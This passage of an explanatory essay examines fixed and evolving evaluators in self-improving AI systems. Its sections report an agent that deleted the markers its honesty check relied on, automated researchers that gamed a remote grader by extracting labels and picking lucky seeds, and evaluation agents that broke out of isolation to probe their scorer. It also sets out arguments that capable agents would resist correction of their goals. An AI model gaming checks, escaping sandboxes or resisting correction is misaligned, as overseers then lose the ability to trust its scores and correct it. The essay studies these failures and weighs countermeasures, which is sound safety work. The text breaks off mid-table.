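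Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which remains a long-term aim. Their runs levelled off within a few hundred rounds, even though the hyperagents could rewrite their improver throughout. The researchers suspect the fixed tasks and fixed evaluator may be the reason, and suggest letting both change along with the agents.

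## Replacing the evaluator while a reference test stays fixed

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a fixed evaluator can stall a search. In a control run, one AI reviewer judged an agent's scientific papers from start to finish, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the papers used for scoring. From then on, a better writer could not score higher than a worse one. Alex Iacob says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that the test defines progress as well as measuring it.

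Changing E during the run would restore the signal, but the system would then need a way to choose the new evaluator. Choosing the reviewer that gave its writers the highest scores would favor one that accepts every paper, while choosing the harshest would favor one that rejects every paper. Under either rule, we could no longer judge from a change in score whether the papers had improved.

Some tasks avoid this difficulty. In Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, a language model writes small programs that fight for control of a virtual machine in the game Core War. Each new opponent changes the test, but the rules of the game still settle who wins. Papers have no such rules, so Iacob and colleagues use a reference set instead, a fixed collection of examples that people have already judged. The agents face a changing evaluator, while the evaluators themselves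 face a test that never changes. (The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis of 1973, that species have to keep adapting because the species around them do.)

### How the system changes its evaluator

Each variant in the Red Queen Gödel Machine is one codebase containing a task agent, an evaluator and an improver. In the paper-writing runs, these are a writer, a reviewer and a program that can edit all three parts. The search therefore produces new reviewers as well as new writers.

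The system divides the run into epochs. At the start of each epoch, it freezes a copy of one reviewer, and this copy scores every writer until the epoch ends, so the search within an epoch is an ordinary one with a fixed evaluator. The search alternates between editing variants and testing them. It chooses parents by the results of all their descendants, a method from an earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The number of variants grows roughly as the number of evaluations to the power 0.6. After 1,000 evaluations there are about 63 variants, with an average of 16 evaluations each.

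An epoch ends at a checkpoint, where the current reviewer competes with challengers from the archive on the reference set. For papers, this set contains 100 real submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected by conferences. The system does not simply compare the shares that each reviewer gets right. It uses a cautious lower bound:

b = the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong).

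In other words, given these results and no prior opinion, there is a 95% chance that the reviewer's true accuracy is above b. Suppose the current reviewer has judged 100 papers and got 80 right, so its b is about 0.73. A challenger that got 9 out of 10 right has a higher raw accuracy, but its b is only 0.64, so it loses. A challenger that got 90 out of 100 right has a b of about 0.84 and replaces the current reviewer, which would have stayed in a tie.

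In a July article about the work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues write that a challenger wins only when they are fairly sure it is statistically better. The rule is weaker than that because it compares two lower bounds. A challenger with 81 right out of 100 would replace a current evaluator with 80, although chance could easily explain the difference. The bound protects against a lucky result on a few examples, but not against near-ties. In one coding run, the system changed its code reviewer 11 times but used only 8 different reviewers, so it must have brought some back after replacing them.

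After replacing a reviewer, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 18 of 20 papers by writer X, and its stricter replacement accepts 10 of 20 by a newer writer, Y. If the system kept both sets of scores, X would rank far above Y, even if the new reviewer would accept only 4 of X's papers. Scores that never depended on a reviewer, such as a program's test results, remain valid.

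Iacob and colleagues tested the effect of erasing old scores against a control run that kept them. In the control run, the ranking of variants after each change of reviewer had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the ranking before it, so the new reviewer hardly affected the search. With erasure, the ranking changed much more, though the best line of descent survived. The effect of erasure on quality is less certain, because the best reviewer agreed with 95.0% of the reference decisions with erasure and 92.9% without it, and both figures are uncertain by about 10 points. Replacing the reviewer seems to matter more than erasing the scores, since the run with a fixed reviewer reached only 78.2%.

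The program that administers the tests also has to stay the same. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of self-improvement on business tasks, uses an AI agent to set out files, launch tests and collect results. This agent gives no grades, but it could lower a score by matching a skill with the wrong test. *GDPevo* therefore keeps the test-running agent's model, prompt, permissions and retry rules the same for all the agents it compares. The Red Queen Gödel Machine likewise keeps its scoring software out of the improver's reach.

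### What a change of evaluator costs

After scores are erased, the system has to re-score its old variants to recover the lost information. Evaluation already used 65% to 69% of all tokens in the three main runs with GPT-5.5. (A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of one, and companies charge for model use by the token.) If the evaluator could change at any time, the system might spend most of its budget on re-scoring.

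Take a run of 1,000 evaluations, each of which produces one score. A change after evaluation number c erases at most c scores. If the evaluator changed after every evaluation, the worst case would be

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 999 = 499,500 re-scorings.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine instead doubles the interval each time, with checkpoints after evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. Even if the evaluator changed at every checkpoint, the total would be

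1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023.

| When the evaluator can change | Most re-scorings in a run of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| After every evaluation | 499,500 |
| After every 100 evaluations | 4,500 |
| After evaluations 1, 2, 4, …, 512 | 1,023 |

With doubling intervals, the total number of re-scorings never exceeds twice the number of evaluations. With equal intervals, it grows with the square of the run's length, so a run ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many re-scorings. The actual number is usually lower because the system re-scores an old variant only if the search returns to it. Until then, the system has less evidence about that variant.

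Doubling also delays the use of reviewers discovered late in a run. In a run of 1,000 evaluations, an excellent reviewer that appears at evaluation 520 never scores anything, because the next checkpoint would be at 1,024. But the reviewer chosen at 512 guides almost half of the run, which is useful if later reviewers tend to be better.

### Results on code, papers and proofs

The main baseline is a version of Hyperagents that uses the same search method but a fixed evaluator. The table gives results from the paper's October 2026 revision on tasks that were not used in the search.

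| Task and measure | Evaluator replaced | Evaluator fixed | Another comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot coding exercises, solved | 71.7% | 69.9% | – |
| DeepSWE software tasks, solved | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.8% (same model, standard scaffold) |
| Papers, mean acceptance by four AI reviewers | 38.8% | 21.8% | – |
| Proofs, mean score out of 7 | 4.33 | 3.73 | 4.07 (hand-built system) |
| Proofs, full credit | 48.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% (hand-built system) |

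On Polyglot, the difference is three tasks out of 166. Iacob and colleagues make a stronger claim there about token use, reporting in July that the system reached a higher pass rate with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the best earlier method. They explain that running the tests requires a long session of edits and tool calls, while the learned code reviewer starts out as a single question to a model. A reviewer that uses few tokens can therefore be useful even when good tests exist.

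The October revision's main coding result is on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The earlier saving in tokens did not recur there, as the search used 587 million tokens to reach its best coder, against 429 million for the baseline. The 7.1-point lead is only two tasks out of 28, less than one standard error. When both coders ran with the model's reasoning effort set to high, the lead shrank to one task.

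The replaced reviewers also probably did not lead the search to that coder. According to Iacob and colleagues, every DeepSWE reviewer before the last one accepted nearly all patches, including those that failed the tests, which gave the search almost no signal. The system produced its winning coder after only three of the 11 changes. A later reviewer may have helped pick this coder out of the archive, but it can't have guided the edits that created it. Shared code is another possible explanation. In this run, 83% of the accepted patches that changed code either changed code that both roles used or changed both roles, so an edit that improved the reviewer could also have improved the coder.

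The result for papers is much larger than the noise. Four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. The two searches used similar numbers of tokens, 44.6 million and 42.5 million. One of the reviewers came from the Red Queen Gödel Machine itself and might have favoured its own writer, but without that reviewer the average acceptance rates are still 42.0% and 25.7%. A search with 221.8 million tokens raised acceptance by the full panel only from 38.8% to 40.5%.

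All four reviewers were language models, however, and no person read the generated papers. One reviewer accepted 2% of the new writer's papers, while another accepted 81%. The experiment shows that the writer became better at satisfying several AI reviewers, including some it had not trained against, but it does not show whether the writer's papers contain better science.

The best prover had the highest mean score on the proof problems, but the hand-built system produced more full-credit proofs. The prover's mean also depends on a grader that evolved alongside it. With only the other two graders, its mean falls to 4.03, against 4.08 for the hand-built system and 3.60 for the fixed-evaluator baseline. Its rate of full credit falls to 42.5%, against 55.0% for the hand-built system. These comparisons are imprecise because there were only 20 problems. Coming close to the hand-built system is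 still a respectable result, because that system relies on rules that experts wrote for Olympiad problems and the search started without any.

### When the reference set becomes the limit

The reference set stays constant and out of the agents' reach, which prevents the evaluators from drifting but also limits how good they can become. Past conference decisions record only whether a paper was accepted, so a reviewer that could also tell a good paper from a great one would score no higher at a checkpoint. If the old decisions were biased, a reviewer that reproduced the bias would score higher than one that corrected it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that improvement beyond the reference set has to come from additional objectives.

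Their proposal is to keep the fixed examples as a guardrail and stop using them as the target. They have tried one additional objective, which deals with leniency towards AI-written papers. The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of a sample of human papers but 64% to 86% of the papers by the three AI writers. To correct this, the system collects the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer accepted and rewards its successors for rejecting them. Apart from the allowance for small samples, a reviewer's score is then

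Q = 0.5 × (share of accepted human papers it accepts) + 0.25 × (share of rejected human papers it rejects) + 0.25 × (share of the collected AI papers it rejects).

A reviewer that rejects everything or accepts everything scores 0.5. A reviewer that gets 80% of both kinds of human paper right and rejects 60% of the collected papers scores 0.75. The human decisions therefore still limit how harsh the reviewer can become.

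The search found a reviewer that accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the new system's AI papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for its predecessor and 88% for the baseline's reviewer. Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally strict with both kinds of paper. Equal acceptance rates would show that only if the two sets of papers were equally good, and nobody has checked whether they were. If they weren't, a fairer reviewer might accept far fewer AI papers or far more.

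The formula is also not yet a strict guardrail. The human decisions still make up three-quarters of the target, but a reviewer can offset lower accuracy on them by rejecting more AI papers. If its accuracy falls by 10 points on both kinds of human paper, its score drops by 0.075, and rejecting another 30% of the collected AI papers makes up the loss. A strict guardrail would set a minimum accuracy on the reference set and disqualify any reviewer below it.

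### A model that judges its own work

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) use no reference set in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*. In their method, MASS, one model does the work, proposes better ways to organise it and judges the results. They argue that on open-ended research, a model's output may eventually exceed what even experts can reliably assess, which would leave the model itself as the best available judge.

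Each cycle of MASS has two stages. In the first, the model divides a research task among several copies of itself and writes down each copy's role and what it should pass to the others. It carries out this plan, compares the result with its best so far and writes a revised plan. In the second stage, it carries out the best plan 18 times, ranks the results and keeps about the top 15 for training. Fine-tuning on the records of those runs teaches the model to work this way without being given the plan. The updated model then takes over all three jobs for the next cycle.

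So A, M and E all change together, and nothing checks whether the new model is a better judge than the old one. At the checkpoint, the Red Queen Gödel Machine would reject a reviewer that did worse on the reference set, but MASS would still use it to choose the next round of training data. People still supply the tasks, the judging instructions and the training procedure, but none of these would reveal that the judge had got worse.

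Two models from other developers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, provide an outside check afterwards by comparing the finished work of different generations. In the main experiment, their verdicts never reach the model being trained and play no part in selecting it. This makes them a better held-out test than a reference set already used to decide many promotions. But they can't stop or correct the loop, so if the model's judgement had deteriorated, Lee and colleagues would have found out only after training on its choices.

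That didn't happen in either of the two cycles. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with the outside judges 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. On three tasks kept out of training, the outside judges preferred the final model's work to the original's in 69.9% of their verdicts. There is also some evidence that the model became a better improver. When the original model carried out plans written by both generations, the updated model's plans won 64% of the comparisons. This resembles a swap test, because the same model carried out both sets of plans, but each generation had also tested and judged its own plans while developing them.

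Public benchmarks give a less favourable picture:

| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, tasks solved | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench, mean score out of 10 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| MLR-Bench, papers delivered | 31 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| MLR-Bench, mean score of delivered papers | 3.07 | 2.88 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks solved | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved | 62.6% | 61.1% |

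On MLR-Bench, which requires a complete machine-learning paper, a missing paper scores zero. The mean score rose because the model finished more papers. The finished papers scored slightly lower on average, perhaps because some of the extra ones were on harder topics. AstaBench, another research benchmark, shows the same pattern. Scores on the last two benchmarks, which rely on tests of working code, fell slightly. The falls could be noise, but there is no sign of the improvement found in the AI judges' scores.

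The 93% agreement is also with other language models, which may share the trained model's preferences. Lee and colleagues could add a gate by having people rank about a hundred pairs of results and promoting a new judge only if it agreed with their rankings at least as often as the old one did. They would need a separate set of pairs to report progress. If no person or other model could assess the work, neither this gate nor the comparison that showed the judge improving from 73% to 93% would be possible.

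## How the fixed level fails

A standard can be bad even if engineers keep it constant and out of an agent's reach. The coding agent's test suite could fail in three ways. The tests may be wrong from the start, the agent may find a way to pass sound tests without fixing the bugs, or it may get into the server that holds the suite and change the tests. The score goes up in each case, as it does when the agent really improves.

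### Tests that are wrong from the start

Suppose 32 of the suite's 200 tests are faulty, so that only an incorrect fix passes them. That is 16%, about the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's audit found to have faulty tests. The agent starts with 120 passes, all on sound tests. It can reach 168 by getting better at fixing bugs, and until then the faulty tests do little harm. But every pass beyond 168 requires a wrong fix, so an agent that reaches 195 has learned to produce at least 27 wrong fixes.

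A weak improver could work with this suite for months without doing damage, but a stronger one does damage because it is better at raising the score. The 190th pass looks the same in the logs as the 150th, so the engineers would have to learn about the problem from outside the loop, perhaps from customer complaints.

Once they know the tests are faulty, they can replace them in an afternoon. According to a well-known argument, correcting a more capable agent might be harder, because the agent would try to keep its current goal.

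### Why an agent might protect its goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). By "drives" he meant tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless its designers counteract them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained why protecting the goal is one of these drives. A goal-seeking system chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal, and it judges changes to its own code the same way. A faster algorithm will serve the goal from then on, so the system has a strong reason to adopt it. But a rewrite that changes the goal creates a successor that works for something else. For example, a system that loves books would reject a change that made it want to burn them, because burning books would be terrible by its present goal.

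Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use next. The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for less by a factor γ. If every step has the same utility u, the total value is

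u + γu + γ²u + … = u / (1 − γ).

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets a typed command replace the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play earns 0.6 per step. An agent with the new utility function has no reason to play well, so suppose it earns only 0.1 per step by the original utility function.

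| Kind of agent | How it judges the future | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, as if its behaviour could not change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for its changed behaviour | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the rewrite and may then care only about stopping anyone from reversing it. The ignorant agent has no preference, so it could damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues prove that however a realistic agent modifies itself, it will keep choosing actions that are optimal by its original utility function. It can still speed up its own code, for example, and its designers don't need to penalize self-modification.

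The proof holds whether or not the utility function is good. Suppose the coding agent were realistic and its goal were to pass the suite with the 32 faulty tests. If the engineers repaired those tests, its successors would learn to write correct fixes and would pass about 168 of the old tests instead of 195. The agent would judge the repair by its present goal, under which 27 fewer tests would pass, so it would have a reason to prevent the repair. It would have the same reason to protect a perfect suite from a careless or malicious edit.

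Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if designers specify the utility function wrongly and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If designers want the agent's goal to develop as it learns what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning, because its present goal is better served if the goal never changes. It may also stop exploring unfamiliar options if exploration lowers its expected utility. These problems get worse as agents become more capable, since an agent is easy to correct when it can't foresee the correction or can't do anything about it.

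### Which agents the argument leaves out

Omohundro mentioned three exceptions in his talk. A utility function could refer to its own stored copy, for example by rewarding the agent for every hour in which that copy has the value zero. A function could take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. And an agent in a conflict could give itself a desire for revenge and show it to rivals to deter them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text from his website, adds agents under pressure. A very poor agent might accept money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer partly changed goals to destruction. All these agents still judge the change by their present goals, so the same reasoning applies to them even though it leads to a different conclusion.

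The theorems show a more serious limit, which is that an agent protects its goal only if it can foresee what a rewrite will do and judges the result by its present utility function. Ignorant agents fail the first condition and hedonistic agents fail the second, although Omohundro expected the drives in systems of any design. He expected different designs to converge because a self-improving agent has a reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will waste its money travelling in circles. But a hedonistic agent is satisfied after one rewrite and doesn't go round in circles, so pressure towards consistency wouldn't obviously turn it into a realistic agent.

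Most of today's self-improving coding agents are not clearly any of the three. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the standard is part of the selection software, and the design doesn't require the language model that writes an edit to maximise its successors' scores. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that agent to resist a new test suite. A wrong standard can still last a long time in such a system, but only because nobody notices it. Whether language models acquire lasting goals in training, and plan around them, is an empirical question.

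Even a realistic agent is guaranteed only to leave its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues point out that it might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. The agent's goal would be unchanged, but its information about whether it had reached that goal would be false. Omohundro recommended defining the goal as games won instead of as the number in a register that counts wins. That is the right goal, but an agent, or an engineer who selects agents, still needs some way to measure how many games the agent has won.

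### A perfect score with the fault still there

In a 2025 experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a false reading of this kind. Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to correct a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's reply as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

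To detect this, the agent's code wrote special markers into the record whenever it used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model had faked a call. Each variant worked on three coding tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding faked calls and, if it avoided them, up to one more for using tools throughout. Its final score was the average across the three tasks.

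Over 150 rounds, the best honest variant scored 1.67. Its lineage had tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call from the text when no tool had run. Another variant scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, so the check could no longer detect fake tool calls, which the model could still make.

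The edit may have been an accident. A comment in the new code describes the change as replacing text markers with a structured format, which a programmer might write after removing too much in a cleanup. The selection rule would treat a deliberate trick the same way as an accident, because it only compares scores, and 2.0 is higher than 1.67. Descendants of the variant with the perfect score would also inherit code without the markers, so the check would miss their faked calls too.

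The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, and they found this kind of gaming more often when the functions were visible. But hiding them wasn't enough, because the agent's own code produced the markers that the check relied on.

### Nine automated researchers and a remote grader

More capable agents gamed a better-protected test in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broad research direction. The agents shared findings on a forum. The weak model, or teacher, had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model, or student, 4 billion. Both had to make simple two-way judgements, such as which of two chat replies people preferred, or whether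 a mathematical answer or a piece of code was correct.

As a formula, the share of the gap that a method closes, or "performance gap recovered", is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy with the new training method, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the student is 75%, the teacher is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

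The agents' 0.97 and the human researchers' 0.23 were both scores on the chat task. The correct labels were not in the sandboxes. An agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the score. The standard was therefore fixed, and the agents had no permission to read or change the labels.

The agents found ways around it. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so it could label answers without help from either model. On the coding task, an agent grouped programs by which language model seemed to have written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct programs. Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them. The weak teacher stands in for people who have to supervise work they can't check, so a method that depends on checking would be useless to them, even though running tests is usually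 a sensible way to check code.

Other tricks exploited the server, which let the agents submit as often as they liked. They trained the same model with many random seeds (different random starting points), kept the version that scored best and sometimes used it to train the next one. They also extracted the correct labels for the five examples they were least certain about by comparing submissions that differed in a single prediction. The submission with the higher score had to have that prediction right.

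It matters how much of the 0.97 came from such tricks. Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to hack, so the shortcuts on mathematics and code can't explain the result. The server tricks could have contributed. Suppose the test has 1,000 examples and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points. One extra correct label then raises the PGR by

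1 / (1,000 × 0.20) = 0.005,

so five stolen labels add at most 0.025. Picking the luckiest of 80 seeds could add about 0.16 if chance affected each score independently. These are illustrative figures, but they suggest that gaming accounts for only a modest part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

Tests on other data also suggest a real but narrow gain. The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding tasks when the researchers adjusted only its settings. Another leading method worked on mathematics but failed on code. One of the top methods raised the score of a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the model's preferences poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

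None of the researchers had predicted the hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. A longer search makes this more likely. Suppose one proposal in 100 contains a trick that beats every honest edit. The chance that a search finds at least one such trick in n proposals is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 55% for 80 proposals and 98% for 400. A more capable improver may also find tricks more often than once in 100 proposals. Gaming doesn't have to increase, though. In AIDE², the measured rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% as the agents improved.

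### Agents that went after the scorer

If an agent can change the standard it is judged by, it no longer needs a clever way to pass. The simplest example is the chess agent's typed command, which rewrites the utility to be 1 at every step, whatever happens on the board. Someone who looked only at that number would think the agent was playing perfectly.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the AI company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), which METR published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

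This finding is evidence that agents will put considerable effort into learning about their evaluator, but not that they altered it. Such knowledge could still help an agent tailor its answers to the scoring and show it where the scores are kept. These agents were probably more inclined to look for a way into the evaluator than a coding agent would be, because a cybersecurity evaluation tests whether agents can find ways into computer systems. The finding also comes from an evaluation rather than a self-improvement run, where a selection rule could have favoured the agents that learned most about the evaluator.

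According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

Isolation becomes harder to maintain as the number of agents grows. If each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 finds one is about 70%. If the agents can also exchange messages, an agent that finds a way out can share it with all the others.

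### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Each of the usual countermeasures leaves a gap:

| Countermeasure | Standard is wrong | Standard is gamed | Standard is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Helps only if it doesn't repeat the mistake | Helps if the trick fails on the new data | Helps if the agent can't reach it too |
| Separate write permissions | No help | Helps only if they also protect the evidence that the evaluator reads | Main defence, until an agent gets past it |
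| Log of changes | Little help | Helps if someone reads it | Helps if the agent can't edit it |
| Rollback | Restores an older agent with the same wrong standard | Removes the trick once someone finds it | Can't undo damage outside the system |
| Human review | Main defence | Helps if the reviewer understands the edit | Helps if it happens before the edit takes effect |

Held-out tests have the most direct evidence, and it is mixed. The grader in the weak-to-strong experiment included test data from different sources, such as harder competition problems for mathematics, but Wen and colleagues found that the mathematics and coding shortcuts worked on that data too. They conclude that researchers should search on several datasets at once and test the resulting ideas on entirely new ones. Limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only at about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.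 With any more practical limit, the agents submitted more carefully but used the same tricks.

A held-out test also can't correct a mistake it shares with the original tests. If the coding agent's engineers write 200 new tests with the same misunderstanding, about 32 will be faulty too. The agent's score will stay about as high on the new tests, so the engineers will be more confident than before.

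Write restrictions need to protect the code that produces the evaluator's evidence as well as the evaluator. In the experiment with the markers, the agent couldn't see the checking functions, but it could edit the code that produced their evidence. The researchers could have prevented this by having the sandbox itself record every tool call. In the Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran agent-written code in containers with no general access to outside networks and hid the test tasks from the agents. They say this prevents direct leaks from the test but does not stop an agent from gaming the training score.

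Omohundro doubted in 2008 that barriers would hold. He argued that if a change serves a capable system's goal, the system will treat any barrier to it as another problem to solve. The Hugging Face attack fits that prediction. Permissions are still useful, because a barrier that stops most attempts reduces the number of incidents, and an attempt to get past it can alert the engineers.

Good anecdotal evidence supports keeping logs. The record of code changes let Zhang and colleagues see how their perfect-scoring agent had removed the markers. They also say that the archive makes rollback possible, but they did not measure how quickly someone would find a bad edit or how many descendants would also have to be removed. Rollback also cannot reverse effects outside the archive. OpenAI could restore an earlier agent after the attack, but that would not undo the intrusion at Hugging Face.

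### Can people review changes fast enough?

Human review is the only countermeasure in the table that directly addresses a wrong standard, but it is also the slowest. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit or interpret them, and that safeguards such as sandboxes may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. They think society will have to balance the benefits of these systems against how far people are willing to trust them without constant checking, rather than rely only on absolute guarantees or complete understanding.

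The objection does not yet apply to experiments this small. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 variants in about two weeks, or fewer than six a day. At half an hour each, one person could read every edit in under three hours a day. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in eight days, so someone reading only those would have had less than one a day. The objection is harder to dismiss for a company with tens of thousands of agents. At Anthropic, people already see only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that software flags.

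Reading a random sample helps less than one might hope. If reviewers read a fraction r of all edits and k of the edits contain the same trick, the chance of reading at least one of those is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

If reviewers check 5% of edits, a trick used in 20 edits has a 64% chance of being found, but one used in a single edit has only a 5% chance. Removing the markers took a single edit, and every descendant would have inherited its effects.

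Engineers can always make review keep up by making the loop wait, so that no variant becomes a parent until someone has read the edit that produced it. The claim that review can't keep pace therefore often means that a company doesn't want to accept the delay, perhaps for strong commercial reasons, even though people could check the edits.

Edits that nobody understands are a harder problem, because waiting doesn't help. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with the ideas themselves. The agents' methods grew more complex early in the search, then stayed about as complex while scores kept rising. But the researchers expect ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only results, and they suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow. That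 would add legibility to the standard, and agents might learn to write explanations that only look clear.

A more modest approach is to have software determine when people must look. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a component that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. It could stop the loop whenever an edit touches logging code or a score jumps to its maximum. Either rule would have caught the variant that removed the markers, but not the coding agent whose score rose slowly from 168 to 195 on faulty tests.

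## What automating the higher levels does to the speed of progress

One person could read every edit in a run that makes six variants a day. Once AI does most of the improving, people's ability to keep up will depend on whether the pace rises once and settles or keeps rising.

### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson

The argument that progress will keep speeding up comes from I. J. Good's 1965 article. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

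"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine would be better than its designer, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

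Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its modern form in a 2008 blog post, "Recursive Self-Improvement". He held that people have improved their tools, their science and their ways of organising work, but the design of the human brain has so far remained a fixed level because none of these improvements let people redesign it. An AI that could rewrite the code it thinks with would remove that fixed level. Yudkowsky expected the resulting feedback either to die out quickly or to keep accelerating, because a steady pace in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

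Yudkowsky also discussed Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It could change its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used to find new rules, yet it ran out of improvements. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of the insight needed to search well. So even on his account, a program that can change how it improves itself won't necessarily keep improving.

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky that year and expected slower, more widely shared growth. An economy already improves its own means of improvement, since better tools help make better tools, and this has mostly produced steady growth. Hanson thought progress comes from many small innovations by many people, so one project was unlikely to outgrow everyone else. He also wanted Yudkowsky to test his concepts against the history of growth before basing such a large prediction on them.

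They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and how concentrated the improvement would be. The AI companies of 2026 look more like Hanson's picture of concentration, because their progress depends on large staffs, purchased chips and paying customers as well as on AI. That doesn't settle the disagreement about speed.

### How the improver shapes the curve

A simple equation separates the possible answers. Let C be capability on some scale, and let it grow at the rate

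dC/dt = k × C^p,

where k is a constant and p measures how strongly the improver's power depends on C. With C = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 per month, the results are:

| Improver | p | C after 5 months | After 9 months | After 9.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| Gains less than in proportion to C | 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| Gains in proportion to C | 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
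| Gains more than in proportion to C | 2 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 100 |

C grows linearly when the improver is constant and exponentially when the improver is proportional to C. In the last row, C = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which becomes infinite at ten months. No real machine can do that, so some limit missing from the equation must slow growth before then.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that people often confuse. Self-sustaining acceleration means that the percentage growth rate rises even though outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay constant. An intelligence explosion means that capability goes to infinity in finite time. When p is 0.5, neither happens, although C rises by a little more each month than the month before.

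The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. Suppose the length of task an agent can handle doubles every four months. This progress is an exponential curve on a chart of task length, but a straight line on an index that adds one point per doubling. A straight line on a benchmark index is therefore no evidence that the improver is not improving. It is more useful to check whether the line has become steeper.

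### How much each doubling of research buys

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, reduce the question to one number. Their returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software is more efficient when it needs less computation to reach a given level of capability.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is harder, and needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Twice the researchers on 2^(1/r) times the work take

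2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings if the first takes a year |
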